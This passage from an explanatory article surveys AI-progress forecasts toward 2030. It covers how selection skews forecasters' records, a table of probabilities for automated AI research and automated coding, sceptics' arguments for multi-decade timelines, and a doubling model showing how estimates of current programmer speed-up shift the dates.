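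Other predictions came true late. OpenAI called 2025 the "year of agents", and by December many people were mocking the phrase. Many software engineers did not feel that coding agents were reliable enough to be extremely useful until early 2026. A strict grader would mark the prediction wrong, although it missed by only a few months.

### What selection does to the record

Famous forecasts are a poor sample for calculating a success rate because people remember forecasts that look prophetic or foolish and forget the rest. Suppose 100 people each make ten predictions, each with a 50% chance of coming true. On average, one of the 100 will get at least nine right by luck alone. That person's predictions will circulate widely, and readers who see only those predictions will overestimate the forecaster's skill.

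Forecasters who publish their own grades may also differ from those who don't, and self-graders decide what counts as close enough. Complete records avoid some of these problems. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of the forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Even with a complete record, the success rate depends on how bold the forecasts were, because someone who forecasts only near-certainties can score 100% while giving readers little new information.

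Surveys in which everyone answers the same questions are more informative about bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews one such survey, from the AI Digest. Participants were too optimistic about coding, expecting a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half of the actual figure.

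Almost all of this evidence comes from forecasts made one to three years ahead. Predictions for 2030 cannot be checked yet, so a good record of predicting next year's benchmark scores is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting 2030.

### Scenarios and probabilities for 2030

The OECD has set out four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider this whole range plausible in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Shortages of data or energy could cause a stall or a slowdown, and AI that speeds up AI research could cause an acceleration. Results since February 2026 suggest that a stall had not already begun by then, but one could still start in 2028.

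Other forecasters give probabilities, though for different milestones:

- An Automated Coder only has to make human programmers dispensable at a leading AI company.
- Full automation of AI research and development also requires AI to choose the ideas and judge the results. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox in mid-2026, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for this.
- Todd asks when AI could have transformative effects, such as greatly accelerating science or AI research itself, whether or not people call it AGI.
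- Surveys of AI researchers ask about machines that outperform people at every task, and separately about the automation of all labor. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report the results of the most recent large survey, from 2023.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | February 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | 10% by the end of 2026 |
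| Kokotajlo | Mid-2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Full automation of AI research and development | 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Todd | October 2026 | Transformative AI | 40% within a few years, another 30% before 2036 |
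| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Automation of all labor | 50% by 2116 |

Todd gives the remaining 30% to other outcomes, including a long period in which AI improves at clearly defined tasks but remains a tool. He warns that each of his figures could easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. Halstead's model gave 70% by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, but he lowered both because they seemed too confident.

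The older rows need the most caution. Greenblatt's estimate predates the fast progress of 2026. The researchers answered before o1 existed, and their medians had already moved from 2060 to 2047 and from 2164 to 2116 in one year. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), a panel of experts and successful forecasters also raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040 between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

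The heads of AI companies tend to give shorter timelines, and they have a commercial interest in doing so. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was more confident than ever that powerful AI was two to three years away, which would put its arrival no later than January 2028. Todd thinks the executives are too optimistic, but he also thinks it is overconfident to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10%.

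### The sceptics

In 2025, Epoch AI published Ege Erdil's article *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. 80,000 Hours describes it as probably the most influential argument against AGI arriving soon. Erdil expects AI to transform the world, but over roughly 30 years.

One argument for such long timelines is that much innovation comes from learning by doing across the whole economy, so reasoning on a computer would achieve little until robots and companies could test its results. If that is right, AI's mathematical results in 2026 are weak evidence for short timelines, because proving a theorem doesn't require a factory, laboratory or customers. Progress in fields where ideas have to be tested in the physical world would be much better evidence, but those fields have changed far less so far.

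In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI couldn't learn most jobs without continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training ends. He argued that this ability would probably require a larger breakthrough. Todd thinks that more pretraining, combined with models that can take in far more text at once, might be enough. Epoch AI's later board-game results weaken the claim that current methods can't produce learning from practice, but they don't show whether AI could learn a whole job.

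In early 2025, some sceptics concluded that AGI would not even be close on January 1, 2030, partly because they thought the steps from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to the small reasoning model o3-mini had been only moderate. Those steps were about 13 and 15 points on the ECI, which has no threshold separating moderate steps from large ones. The sceptics relied more on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and on which every model up to GPT-4.5 had scored below 1%.

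That evidence no longer holds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 55% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in one test without writing out any reasoning, up from 1% for GPT-5.5. The sceptics' other main point, that AI had little visible effect on companies' productivity or on jobs, has held up better, because AI still often fails when an employer judges the whole result. A forecaster could accept that point and still expect rapid change, since AI's success rate on paid freelance projects has risen steeply.

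### Target, inputs or curve?

The choice of target produces the largest gaps between forecasts. The same group of researchers put the automation of all labor 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task. Automating all labor also requires companies to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a remarkably long time to allow for that. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same milestone can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. They add that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data, so better definitions would not end the dispute.

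Assumptions about growth in computing power and research staff have a modest effect on forecasts before 2030 and a larger one on forecasts for later dates. At 65% of its original pace, *AI 2027*'s transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the AI Futures Project allowed for slower growth in both inputs, the dates moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Todd expects the yearly chance of a breakthrough to fall substantially if AI has not begun to contribute to AI research by 2028–2032, because computing power and the research workforce will then be growing more slowly.

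A government could also slow the inputs deliberately. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, and Todd's assume no major pause. Both sets of probabilities are therefore too high if strict regulation is likely.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt use the same milestone, full automation of AI research and development, so they mainly disagree about how fast time horizons will grow. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that successively shorter doubling times would make time horizons grow at least twice as fast as his 170-day trend. He put Kokotajlo's estimate at about 35%. Greenblatt also expected about two years between AI that reliably completes month-long benchmark tasks and AI that fully automates research engineering, while Kokotajlo expected less.

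Even with an agreed target and curve, forecasters can disagree about where AI is now. The simplest model in the August update starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers at AI companies. It assumes that this speed-up, minus 1, doubles every T months until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months remaining = T × log₂((required speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

| Assumptions | Current speed-up | T | Required speed-up | Automated Coder |
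|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 times | 5 months | 20 times | May 2028 |
| Faster growth | 2 times | 3.5 months | 20 times | November 2027 |
| Higher requirement | 2 times | 5 months | 32 times | September 2028 |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of the speed-up | 4 times | 5 months | 20 times | September 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's lower bound for the speed-up | 1.04 times | 5 months | 20 times | Spring 2030 |

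Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 times delays the date by only about four months. Changing the estimate of the current speed-up moves the date by more than two and a half years, from September 2027 to spring 2030. The lowest estimate comes from a METR study that probably understates the benefit, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The highest comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overstate it.
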